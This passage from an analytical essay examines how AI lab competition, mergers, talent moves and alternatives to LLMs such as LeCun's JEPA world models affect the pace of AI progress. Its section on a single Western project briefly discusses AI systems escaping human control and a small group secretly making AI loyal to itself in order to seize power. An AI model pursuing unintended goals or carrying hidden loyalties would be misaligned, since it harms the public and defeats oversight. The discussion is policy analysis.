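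Epoch AI found that the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The timing fits the idea that rivalry speeds up AI progress, since GPT-4 had just lost its long lead. But reasoning models and rising compute could also explain the acceleration.

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when it reaches a correct answer. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, beat the previous record by 6.6 points, the largest jump since GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Progress in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the organisation METR, also accelerated by 40 per cent in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. If reasoning explains the acceleration,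 one firm's new method mattered more to the pace of progress than the number of firms.

However, progress was not a steady 6 points a year. The best score among models without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points in the 352 days after GPT-4's release, then by 11 points over the following year, between Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Reasoning models don't easily explain the second year's gain, although some of the later models may have been trained on reasoning models' output. Stronger competition could explain it. Another possible explanation, which The Decoder also considers, is that GPT-4 was exceptionally good for its time and other labs needed a year to match it.

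Rising compute would improve models even if there were only one lab. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 3.1 × 10^23 calculations to train GPT-3 and 6.6 × 10^25, about 210 times as many, to train GPT-5, which came out just over five years later. More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model, though. By Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for recent models, xAI used more than seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower.

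Rivalry may also have sped up AI by contributing to the rapid growth in compute, if Microsoft, Google and Amazon built more data centres because they feared falling behind each other. But they may have built them because ChatGPT had shown that people would pay for AI, in which case they might have built nearly as many with fewer labs. The index can't distinguish between these explanations.

The split also doesn't settle whether competition crowds out new ideas. OpenAI introduced reasoning models during a close race, while Anthropic led, which suggests that competition leaves at least some room for new methods. But researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, so reasoning models may have been the kind of engineering that competition encourages. The split probably brought the race to sell chatbots forward by some months. There is much less reason to think that AI would be years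 behind if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

If rivalry between labs is dangerous, one remedy is for labs to combine. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 charter, before Anthropic existed. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

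It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* without mentioning the promise. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But Altman did not say that the principles replaced the charter, and the charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

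Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This would require less of OpenAI than the charter does, because OpenAI could continue as a competitor afterwards. It may also be more realistic, since a company with large investors and long-term data-centre contracts would find it very hard to stop competing for good.

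The original promise is also hard to apply in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each believe they have a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would meet the numerical condition, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not going to build it first. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and shares its values. The promise would work best if one lab were far ahead and its rivals trusted it, but the leading labs have been too close together for that since 2024.

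Even if OpenAI kept the promise, Google and other developers would not be bound by it. There would be one fewer leading lab, but OpenAI's staff and compute would strengthen the project it joined, which might then advance faster than either lab had before.

### The approach to Anthropic in 2023

In November 2023, shortly after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board asked Dario Amodei to replace him and raised the possibility of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, according to two people who spoke to Dastin and Dugar. Amodei declined both proposals. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* attributes his refusal of the job to his position at Anthropic.

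Anthropic may have been more interested at first than this suggests. According to The Information, Ilya Sutskever told lawyers in a deposition, made public about two years later, that Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement" about a merger. Sutskever was on the OpenAI board that had dismissed Altman, so this is one side's memory of a short negotiation. His account is consistent with Anthropic refusing a day or two later.

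A merger probably would not have brought the researchers back together. While the board was looking for a new chief executive, Altman agreed to join Microsoft, and nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees threatened to quit. Non-compete clauses could not have stopped those in California from following him. The merged company could have kept OpenAI's models and code while many of the people who had built them went to Microsoft, which also had the chips. That would still have left two leading labs, with the researchers divided differently between them.

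### One Western project

A government could go further and put all frontier development into one organisation, either by merging the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, examines this idea, mostly with the United States in mind. It concludes that centralising would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this conclusion could easily be wrong.

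The obvious benefit of a merger would be less racing between American companies. Forethought thinks the benefit might be modest, because teams inside one project could still compete and governments could restrain several companies by regulation. Competing companies also have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A monopoly would lose those incentives. The strength of this argument depends heavily on whether effective regulation is likely, and Forethought accepts that it may not be.

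The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. Pooling the country's compute might speed up American AI at first and make a later pause easier, because a bigger lead would allow the United States to slow down when AI became dangerous without falling behind. But China might respond by centralising its own development, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The government would also find it politically awkward to pause a project it had created to beat China.

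A single project would be easier to protect in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them and closer help from American intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it were very large, thieves could get in through more employees and buildings. Forethought thinks the government could instead require strong security at several companies. Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. That is true if all the labs have equally dangerous models, but a thief who steals from a lab well behind the frontier gets a less capable model.

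Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would control the most advanced AI in the West, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to outsiders, and it would probably work closely with the government. In the worst case, a small group could use AI to seize permanent control, perhaps by secretly making the systems loyal to itself, and fewer independent experts would be in a position to notice.

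Rules could reduce this danger. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But Forethought points out that such rules would be policy choices, and a powerful project could persuade the government to drop them. A company with competitors, by contrast, must keep selling good products to survive.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend at below 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many others who work on the problem give. If the risk is much higher, reducing racing matters more, and which humans hold power matters less because the AI may end up holding it.

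Critics who are more worried about this add that every independent project is another chance to build a system that goes disastrously wrong. If five projects each had an independent 5 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5). This probably exaggerates the difference between five projects and one, because the leading labs use similar methods and would tend to fail or succeed together, and a single project might also build five systems. Formal models of AI races are a more careful way to study the effect of the number of competitors.

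### Would centralising slow AI down?

Pooling compute would allow one project to train a larger model than any lab could train alone, but the gain might not last long. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-5 imply that OpenAI increased the compute for its main models by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If three equally large labs combined all their chips, the compute available for one training run would triple once, equal to about a year of growth at that rate. The merged lab would also duplicate less work, but merging wouldn't supply the new chips it would still need every year.

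Poor management could cancel out this gain. A lab's speed depends on thousands of decisions about whom to hire, which ideas to test and how to fix failed training runs, and a badly run lab can make less progress than a well-run one with a tenth of the budget. When several labs compete, the best-managed one can pull ahead. A single project would more likely have average management, and probably more bureaucracy. Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the reasons centralising might slow the United States down. That possibility is a reason for people who want AI to arrive later to favour centralising, and for those who want to stay ahead of China to oppose it.

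Others think that fewer labs could mean faster progress, and that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic might have slowed AI down. They often mention Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and much else in computing and communications. AT&T could pay for long-term research because it had steady profits and didn't have to fear losing customers to a competitor. On this view, several AI labs split the available money and drive down each other's prices, and investors who can't hope for a monopoly invest less and for shorter periods.

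But much of the transistor's later development happened outside Bell Labs. AT&T licensed the invention to other companies, and a 1956 antitrust settlement obliged it to license its existing patents. William Shockley, one of the inventors, left to start his own company in California, and eight of his employees soon left him to found Fairchild Semiconductor, where engineers developed a practical way to manufacture integrated circuits. So the example supports concentrating researchers for the original discovery and dispersing them for the work that followed. AI labs also haven't had trouble raising money so far. Investors have financed several at once, on a scale few would have imagined in 2020, although this might change if profits disappoint.

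Nuclear research offers two more comparisons, but neither is very informative. The Manhattan Project was fast, but hardly anyone had been building an atomic bomb before it, so it mostly added new effort rather than combining existing efforts. Some people argue that fusion research slowed after the 1960s because most of the funding went to one reactor design, the tokamak. Others reply that fusion needed better magnets and materials, and that the field became centralised because the problem was hard and expensive. AI differs from both cases because private companies already have strong commercial reasons to work on it.

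The possible slowdown also complicates Forethought's comparison of one project with several. Most of the dangers depend on how capable AI is rather than on the year. If centralising delays AI, it's misleading to compare the two cases in 2030, say, because the single project would have built a weaker system by then. It would be fairer to compare how much safety research and regulation existed when developers reached the same level of capability in each case. A delay would allow more time for research and regulation, provided that people used it.

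Rising training costs may also concentrate AI development without a government plan. Forethought doubts that this would leave only one project. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could share the revenue equally and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies. A lab that automated its own research might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up, but the government could prevent this, for instance by making the leader sell its somewhat older models to other labs.

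Some arrangements fall between a single project and unrestricted competition. A central organisation could do only the initial training and safety testing, then pass its models to several companies to adapt and sell. Alternatively, the labs could stay separate but need approval from a central body before training a much more capable system. This second option would preserve rival centres of expertise while letting the central body limit the pace. It resembles coordinated restraint more than a merger, and is closer to what Amodei asked for in September 2026. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Amodei called on the industry to slow down and on the American government to help the labs cooperate.

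## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025 and Thinking Machines Lab

A company can concentrate researchers without a merger or a government plan by outbidding their employers, as Meta tried to do in 2025. One of its main targets was Thinking Machines Lab, a new lab whose founders had mostly worked at OpenAI. Meta had plenty of compute but too few people who knew how to train frontier models, while Thinking Machines had such people but much less compute. This difference, and the movement of staff in both directions, make the two companies useful for judging what researchers' know-how is worth and how long researchers stay spread across firms.

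### Whom Meta hired and on what terms

By the spring of 2025, Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, lagged behind the rest of the industry (The Straits Times, *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*). In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for billions of dollars. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

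Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* treated the deal as evidence that large clusters of chips were no longer enough, and that labs needed people who could find the next breakthrough. Sequoia had an interest in this view because it had invested in Safe Superintelligence, which competes on talent. But Meta's position at the time supports the view, since it had the chips and was still behind.

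At the end of June, the press published a staff memo naming eleven recruits. Seven came from OpenAI and most of the rest from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One recruit, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became the new unit's chief scientist.

The names are much more certain than the terms, which the public knows only through leaks and rivals. Sequoia wrote of packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and "seemingly even billions" in the most extreme cases. The best-known figure is the $1.5 billion that Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. 杨 (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, reports that this total assumed the highest possible bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined a few months later for an undisclosed amount, and nobody has shown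 that he received anything close to $1.5 billion.

Wired reported in August 2025 that two recruits had returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes several prized recruits who soon left, some for OpenAI. Tulloch stayed about eleven months. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed leaving until Meta had launched its Muse assistant in September 2026. Meta kept hiring in the meantime. Its recruits in August 2026 included Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

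### From Llama to Muse

Meta released the new unit's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that takes in images as well as text and can use other software. Three more versions followed within five months.

The latest of them, Muse Spark 1.3, came out on 2 September 2026 and ranked third on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from a set of benchmarks. It scored 62 at its strongest setting, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta claimed that it had caught up with both Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On this index that day, it had caught up with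 OpenAI but not quite with Anthropic. Only Meta's partners could use the version that scored 62, so few outsiders could check how well it worked in practice.

Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale, so scores from different months are not comparable. Muse Wonder, which Meta announced in October as a rival to the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude, scored only 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), but this does not show that Meta's models got worse.

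The recruits probably explain a good part of Meta's recovery, since Llama was lagging although Meta already had large data centres, but nobody outside Meta can say how large a part. Meta was close to the frontier about fifteen months after it added people who had trained frontier models elsewhere, as one would expect if know-how is most useful to a firm that already has the compute to use it. But Meta also spent far more on data centres over the same period and reorganised its AI work under new managers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI came close to the leaders without hiring from them on this scale.

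Meta's hiring campaign probably increased the number of leading labs that would have to agree on joint restraint, even though it concentrated researchers in one company. Meta took most of its recruits from labs that stayed at the frontier without them, and used them to get near the frontier itself. In early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have agreed to slow down without worrying much about Meta, but by September 2026 they would have needed Meta to take part.

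### How Thinking Machines began

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines in February 2025. Verdict says she brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her. The chief scientist, John Schulman, was an OpenAI co-founder who joined from Anthropic. In July 2025 the company, which had no product yet, raised about $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, call this the largest seed round (a startup's first major funding round) that Silicon Valley had seen.

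Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. It helps researchers and developers fine-tune open models, which means training an existing model further to do a particular task well. Customers supply the data and decide how to train, while Thinking Machines runs the training on its own machines. This let the company sell its founders' know-how before it had its own model, but its early business depended on models that other firms had trained.

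Thinking Machines Lab would need far more compute to train its own frontier models. In March 2026, it announced an investment from Nvidia and a plan to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next generation of chips (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The company expected to start using the chips in early 2027, two years after its founding. Until then, it had to compete with labs that already had very large clusters.

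### Four co-founders leave

Thinking Machines began with six co-founders: Murati, Schulman, Tulloch, Metz, Barret Zoph and Lilian Weng. Tulloch, Metz, Zoph and Weng had all left by the end of July 2026.

| Co-founder | Earlier employers | Left Thinking Machines | Went to | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta for 11 years, then OpenAI | October 2025 | Meta | Announced departure in September 2026, no destination given |
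| Barret Zoph | Google for six years, then OpenAI | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI | July 2026 | OpenAI, according to press reports | None reported |

All four had come from OpenAI, and three of them went back. Several other early employees also left, including Sam Schoenholz, who returned to OpenAI with Zoph and Metz. Meta had hired five "founding members" by June 2026, according to Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026). That term seems to include early staff as well as co-founders. Стаценко reported in November, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, that a third of the team had left. But Thinking Machines also hired from its rivals, including its current chief technology officer,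 Soumith Chintala, who came from Meta.

The departures had several causes. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", but also mentioned frustration about the lack of a clear product plan. Accounts of Zoph's exit conflict. Murati told staff that the company had dismissed him, while OpenAI said it had been arranging for several weeks to hire him. Weng said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. The Information then reported that she would work at OpenAI on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors.

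Meta may also have started recruiting because it could not buy Thinking Machines. Observer says that Meta's campaign began after Murati rejected a $1 billion takeover offer in mid-2025. That price is hard to believe, since investors valued the company at $12 billion that July. Wired reported at about the same time that Meta had offered one employee there more than $1 billion over several years, so someone may have confused the two offers. Verdict treats the takeover bid itself as a rumour.

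### What Thinking Machines has built

Thinking Machines still released models after the departures. In the first half of 2026 it previewed what it calls interaction models, which take in sound, text and video continuously and can respond without waiting for a prompt. On 15 July it released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training, and uses 41 billion of them at a time. Anyone can download these values, which are also called weights.

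Inkling scored 41 on the Intelligence Index, three points more than the previous best open-weight model from an American developer, but it trailed the best Chinese ones, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* reported. Thinking Machines itself said that Inkling was not the strongest model available. The score was respectable for a company that was seventeen months old and had lost three of its co-founders, but it didn't make Thinking Machines a leading lab.

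A smaller successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. Thinking Machines reported a score of 31, which it said far surpassed its earlier models, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. (The score is lower than Inkling's 41 because of the change of scale.) A few days later, Artificial Analysis gave 36 to Muse Ember, Meta's low-cost model, and 33 to a small DeepSeek model. So Thinking Machines' newest model scored below even Meta's low-cost one, though a larger Inkling 2 might do better.

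Meta has also moved into open-weight models, where Thinking Machines had briefly led among American developers. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which Wang called the most capable American open-weight model to date. He was promoting his own product, but if he was right, Inkling's successor would have to beat a model from a company with far more compute to regain the lead Inkling held in July.

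Investors don't seem discouraged. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of $40 billion or more. By early November the company was about to raise $5 billion at that valuation, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. That is below the $50 billion the company discussed in late 2025, but more than three times its valuation before most of the co-founders left. The former OpenAI researcher had suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI hired Zoph and his colleagues partly to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. If that was the aim, the hires delayed the fundraising at most.

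### Hiring the team without buying the company

Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded to develop superhuman AI with an emphasis on safety, had a similar experience with Meta. Meta tried and failed to buy the company in 2025, and Daniel Gross, the company's co-founder and chief executive, then left for Meta in June. Unlike Tulloch, he was still there in November 2026, and Mint's *Who is Santosh Janardhan?* lists him among the leaders of Meta Compute. After running a new lab that needed chips, he was helping to plan how one of the largest owners of chips obtains and allocates computing capacity.

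A large company can also pay a start-up to release its staff through a licence-and-hire deal. The large company buys a licence to use the start-up's technology, usually a non-exclusive one, and hires the founders and many of the researchers. The start-up passes much of the fee to its shareholders, so investors get roughly what they would have got from a sale. It then continues as a separate company with the remaining staff.

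Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 is the best-known example. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional or historical characters. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Both founders returned with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, mostly people who had trained its models. Character.AI kept its product and users, and began to rely more on models from other developers.

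These deals are quicker than a takeover and usually avoid the review that competition authorities require before a large merger. But in 2024 the British authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at the start-up Inflection counted as a merger, though it then cleared the deal.

A company that pays for researchers can't be sure of keeping them, either. Shazeer left Google again in June 2026 for OpenAI, where he works on methods for building models (Chang 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). He had stayed about 22 months. Google's $2.7 billion also paid for a licence and for bringing in De Freitas and the other researchers.

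In June 2026 Meta hired the team of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for security flaws, and four months later it let the founders and employees go. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Virtue AI had previously worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI (People Matters, *Meta hired an AI safety team*). Its researchers could help several leading labs find dangerous faults while the company was independent, but presumably they were no longer available to Meta's rivals after Meta hired them. Bringing specialists into one lab can therefore reduce the safety work that other labs receive, even if the lab hires them to make its own models safer.

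### Why counting new companies overstates dispersal

New firms spread researchers out, but established labs draw many of them back. These labs can pay more in cash, or in shares that employees can soon sell, while shares in a new lab may take years to become worth anything. Established labs also have more compute, and they can buy a start-up or hire its team when its money runs short or its founders want to leave. Sequoia points out that AI researchers, unlike professional athletes, have short contracts that let them move at any time.

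Suppose that new labs attract 200 senior researchers from leading labs every year, and that a third of those working at new labs return each year. If N is the number at new labs just after one year's arrivals, the number a year later is

N(next year) = ⅔ × N(this year) + 200.

If 200 researchers left for new labs each year, and a third of those already there returned each year, the number at new labs would go from zero to 200, 333, 422, 481 and then 521. A list of company launches would show that 1,000 researchers had left over the five years, but only 521 would still be at new labs. At these rates, the number would never exceed 600. If only a tenth returned each year, 819 would still be there after five years.

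These rates are made up, and Thinking Machines is a poor guide to the true rate because Meta and OpenAI both recruited so heavily there. Anthropic kept its founders through its early years, when nobody was offering AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars. Google and Amazon also supplied it with compute, which removed another reason to leave. If Thinking Machines completes its funding and receives its Nvidia chips, it may lose fewer people than it did in its first eighteen months.

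Following individual researchers and recording where they work each year would measure dispersal better than counting the companies that still exist. Character.AI remained in business after its founders and many of its researchers went to Google, so a count of active firms would include it even though much of the dispersal had ended. But even a return to a leading lab may be brief, as Tulloch's eleven months at Meta and Zoph's seven at OpenAI show.

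### Lost time and shared know-how

Frequent moves slow research down. A newcomer has to learn a different code base and set of plans, and the old team has to finish the work without them. If a senior researcher needs two months to settle in and stays for seven, settling in takes up more than a quarter of their time there. Axios adds that departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. No one has measured these effects across the industry. They are worst at small labs, where one person may run a whole project.

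The know-how these researchers bring could easily be worth more than the time they lose. Metz went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta in about two years. If someone like him saves a team of 200 people two weeks by telling them an approach won't work, the gain is about 100 months of work. This is an inference from what such people know, as no public evidence shows that a particular recruit brought a particular method to Meta. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law also limit what recruits may share. Apple has sued OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees work, and alleges that OpenAI got Apple employees to reveal confidential information while recruiting them.

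Know-how also spreads without anyone changing jobs. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, to produce some of Inkling's training data, so it gained from the work of researchers it had not hired. The more know-how spreads this way, the less difference the movement of researchers makes.

Shared know-how probably helps followers more than leaders. When Meta learns a method that OpenAI already uses, Meta gets closer to the frontier, but the frontier doesn't move. It then advances faster only if the leaders respond to the new pressure, or if researchers combine ideas from several labs into something none of them had. Meta's progress since 2025 is clear evidence of catching up, but much weaker evidence that AI as a whole advanced faster.

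Researchers' constant movement between labs lets them leave one that slows down, but it also helps coordinated restraint by making it harder for a lab to break an agreement secretly. The lab's employees might join a rival within months, and they have friends at most of the other labs.

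## AMI Labs and other new firms working on alternatives to large language models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all build on LLMs, so researchers who move between them mostly carry know-how about the same approach. The founders of some of the best-funded new labs doubt that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence and have left to try other approaches. AMI Labs is the clearest example, because its founder, Yann LeCun, has publicly explained for years what he thinks LLMs lack.

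### Why LeCun left Meta

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after about twelve years. Meta's hiring campaign that summer had left him reporting to Alexandr Wang, whose unit concentrated on LLMs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs in AI, some of them in the research laboratory that LeCun had founded. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he also explained in a conference talk in July why he had left to build world models and why he considers LLMs a dead end. Meta's hiring of LLM researchers therefore probably helped to disperse those working on other approaches.

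Less than a month after LeCun announced his departure, he was in talks to raise money at a valuation of roughly $3.5 billion, Smith (2025) reported. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), had planned to raise about €500 million. In March 2026 it raised $1.03 billion at the same valuation, which excludes the new money. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) lists Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office among the investors. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that AMI had no product or research result of its own at that point. In Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, chief executive Alexandre LeBrun warned that a company starting from fundamental research would not have a product in three months or revenue in six.

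Several of AMI's senior people also came from Meta. LeCun had worked on AMI's main technique at Meta since at least 2022, so Meta's LLM work lost little when he left. Some of the engineers who followed him might have moved to LLM work if they had stayed, but the loss to LLM development was probably smaller than AMI's fame suggests.

### What LeCun thinks LLMs lack

LeCun accepts that LLMs write code well and will become more useful. But The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him telling Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He argues that an LLM learns how people use words without learning how the world behaves, and that it keeps no lasting memory of new experiences. He thinks intelligence starts with action, not language.

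LeCun often supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in around 10^14 bytes, about as much data as a large LLM gets from its training text. But the amount of raw data is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical, while text is a condensed record of what people have found out. People born blind also reach human-level intelligence with far less input.

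An older argument of his concerns errors. If an LLM goes wrong at each word with probability e and cannot recover, an answer of n words is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001, a 1,000-word answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 10,000-word answer has almost none. The formula's weak point is its assumption that the model cannot recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often find and correct their own mistakes, and solve problems with chains of reasoning much longer than it would allow.

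### How a predictive architecture plans

AMI's starting point is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for an image, a sentence or some other input. A JEPA predicts the embedding of what comes next instead of predicting every pixel or word.

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) sets out how a planner of this kind works. An encoder turns what the robot observes into an embedding. A predictor takes this embedding together with a possible action, such as moving the arm 5 centimetres to the left, and predicts the embedding of the next observation. In training, the encoder also processes the observation that really followed, and the training process adjusts both parts to reduce

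‖P(E(o), a) − E(o′)‖² + λR(E).

Here o is the current observation, a is the action, o′ is the next observation, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The first term is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the real one. The second term is a penalty on the encoder, R(E), weighted by λ.

If training only minimized prediction error, it could bring that error to zero by giving every observation the same embedding, which would make the embeddings useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the method to self-driving cars, calls this representation collapse. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a paper that LeCun co-wrote, avoids it with a penalty that makes the embeddings spread out evenly in all directions.

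To plan, the robot also needs an embedding of the goal, which the encoder makes from an observation of the cup on the shelf. The planner tries many action sequences inside the model, feeding each prediction back in to get the next one. It then scores each sequence by how close its last embedding is to the goal's embedding. In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding, the goal is (4, 1) and three sequences end at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (4, 3). Their squared distances from the goal are 9, 1 and 4, so the robot chooses the second sequence. It usually carries out only the first part of that sequence, then looks again and makes a new plan.

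The main attraction is that the model can leave out detail that doesn't matter. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) gives changing light and shifting backgrounds as examples of detail that a model has to represent if it predicts pixels. The drawback is that an encoder may drop a detail that later matters, and engineers can't spot this as easily as an error in a predicted image.

### What these models have done so far

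The best-known test predates AMI. In June 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta, the company published V-JEPA 2, which it had trained on more than a million hours of video. Meta also used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train a version that takes actions into account. Without further training, this version controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. The arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down somewhere else in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts.

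V-JEPA 2 was also faster than a comparable system that plans by generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports about 16 seconds of planning per action for V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes for the video model. Sixteen seconds is still far too slow for most practical work. Meta also published new tests of physical understanding, on which people scored 85 to 95 per cent and V-JEPA 2 scored well below that.

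The method has also produced small models that need little computing power. LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, and its developers could train it on a single chip in a few hours. In simulated control tasks, it learned and planned faster than earlier methods and performed about as well. But it can plan only a short way ahead, and it needs varied recordings labelled with the actions taken. VL-JEPA, which LeCun and some of AMI's future engineers published in December 2025, applies the method to images and language. LeMagIT reports that VL-JEPA, with 1.6 billion parameters, matched the best models of about 2 billion on visual tasks while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

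These gains in efficiency are useful, but they don't come close to general intelligence. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) said that a group of late-May preprints from LeCun's circle supported what a JEPA learns to predict but found that current models remain brittle. Other groups are working on the known weaknesses. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* treats a whole skill as one action, so a few predictions can cover a long task. *LeWAM* (2026) trains one model both to choose actions directly and to check them by prediction, which should reduce the time spent searching for a plan.

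AMI has shown much less. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, quotes Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, as saying that the company was in a "research and building phase". He would not discuss product plans. In March, AMI had promised to publish code and build a community around it. AMI could still do this while keeping its products secret. But spillover from AMI depends on how much it publishes, and it has a growing commercial reason to publish less.

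### Silver's and Sutskever's different bets

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence, in 2026. He wants AI to learn mainly by trial and error. AlphaZero began with random moves, played against itself, and overtook the strongest programs at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within a day. Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that training on human data limits a system to what people already know, and that a system can go further by learning from its own experience.

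Ineffable's approach is harder to apply outside board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. Each game takes little compute, so a computer can play millions and score every one. Starting a company or designing a drug can't be repeated and scored so easily, so Ineffable needs simulators and measures of success that carry over to the real world. Its approach is closer than AMI's to current LLM work, because developers already use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Google therefore probably lost more expertise useful for its LLMs when Silver left than Meta did when LeCun left.

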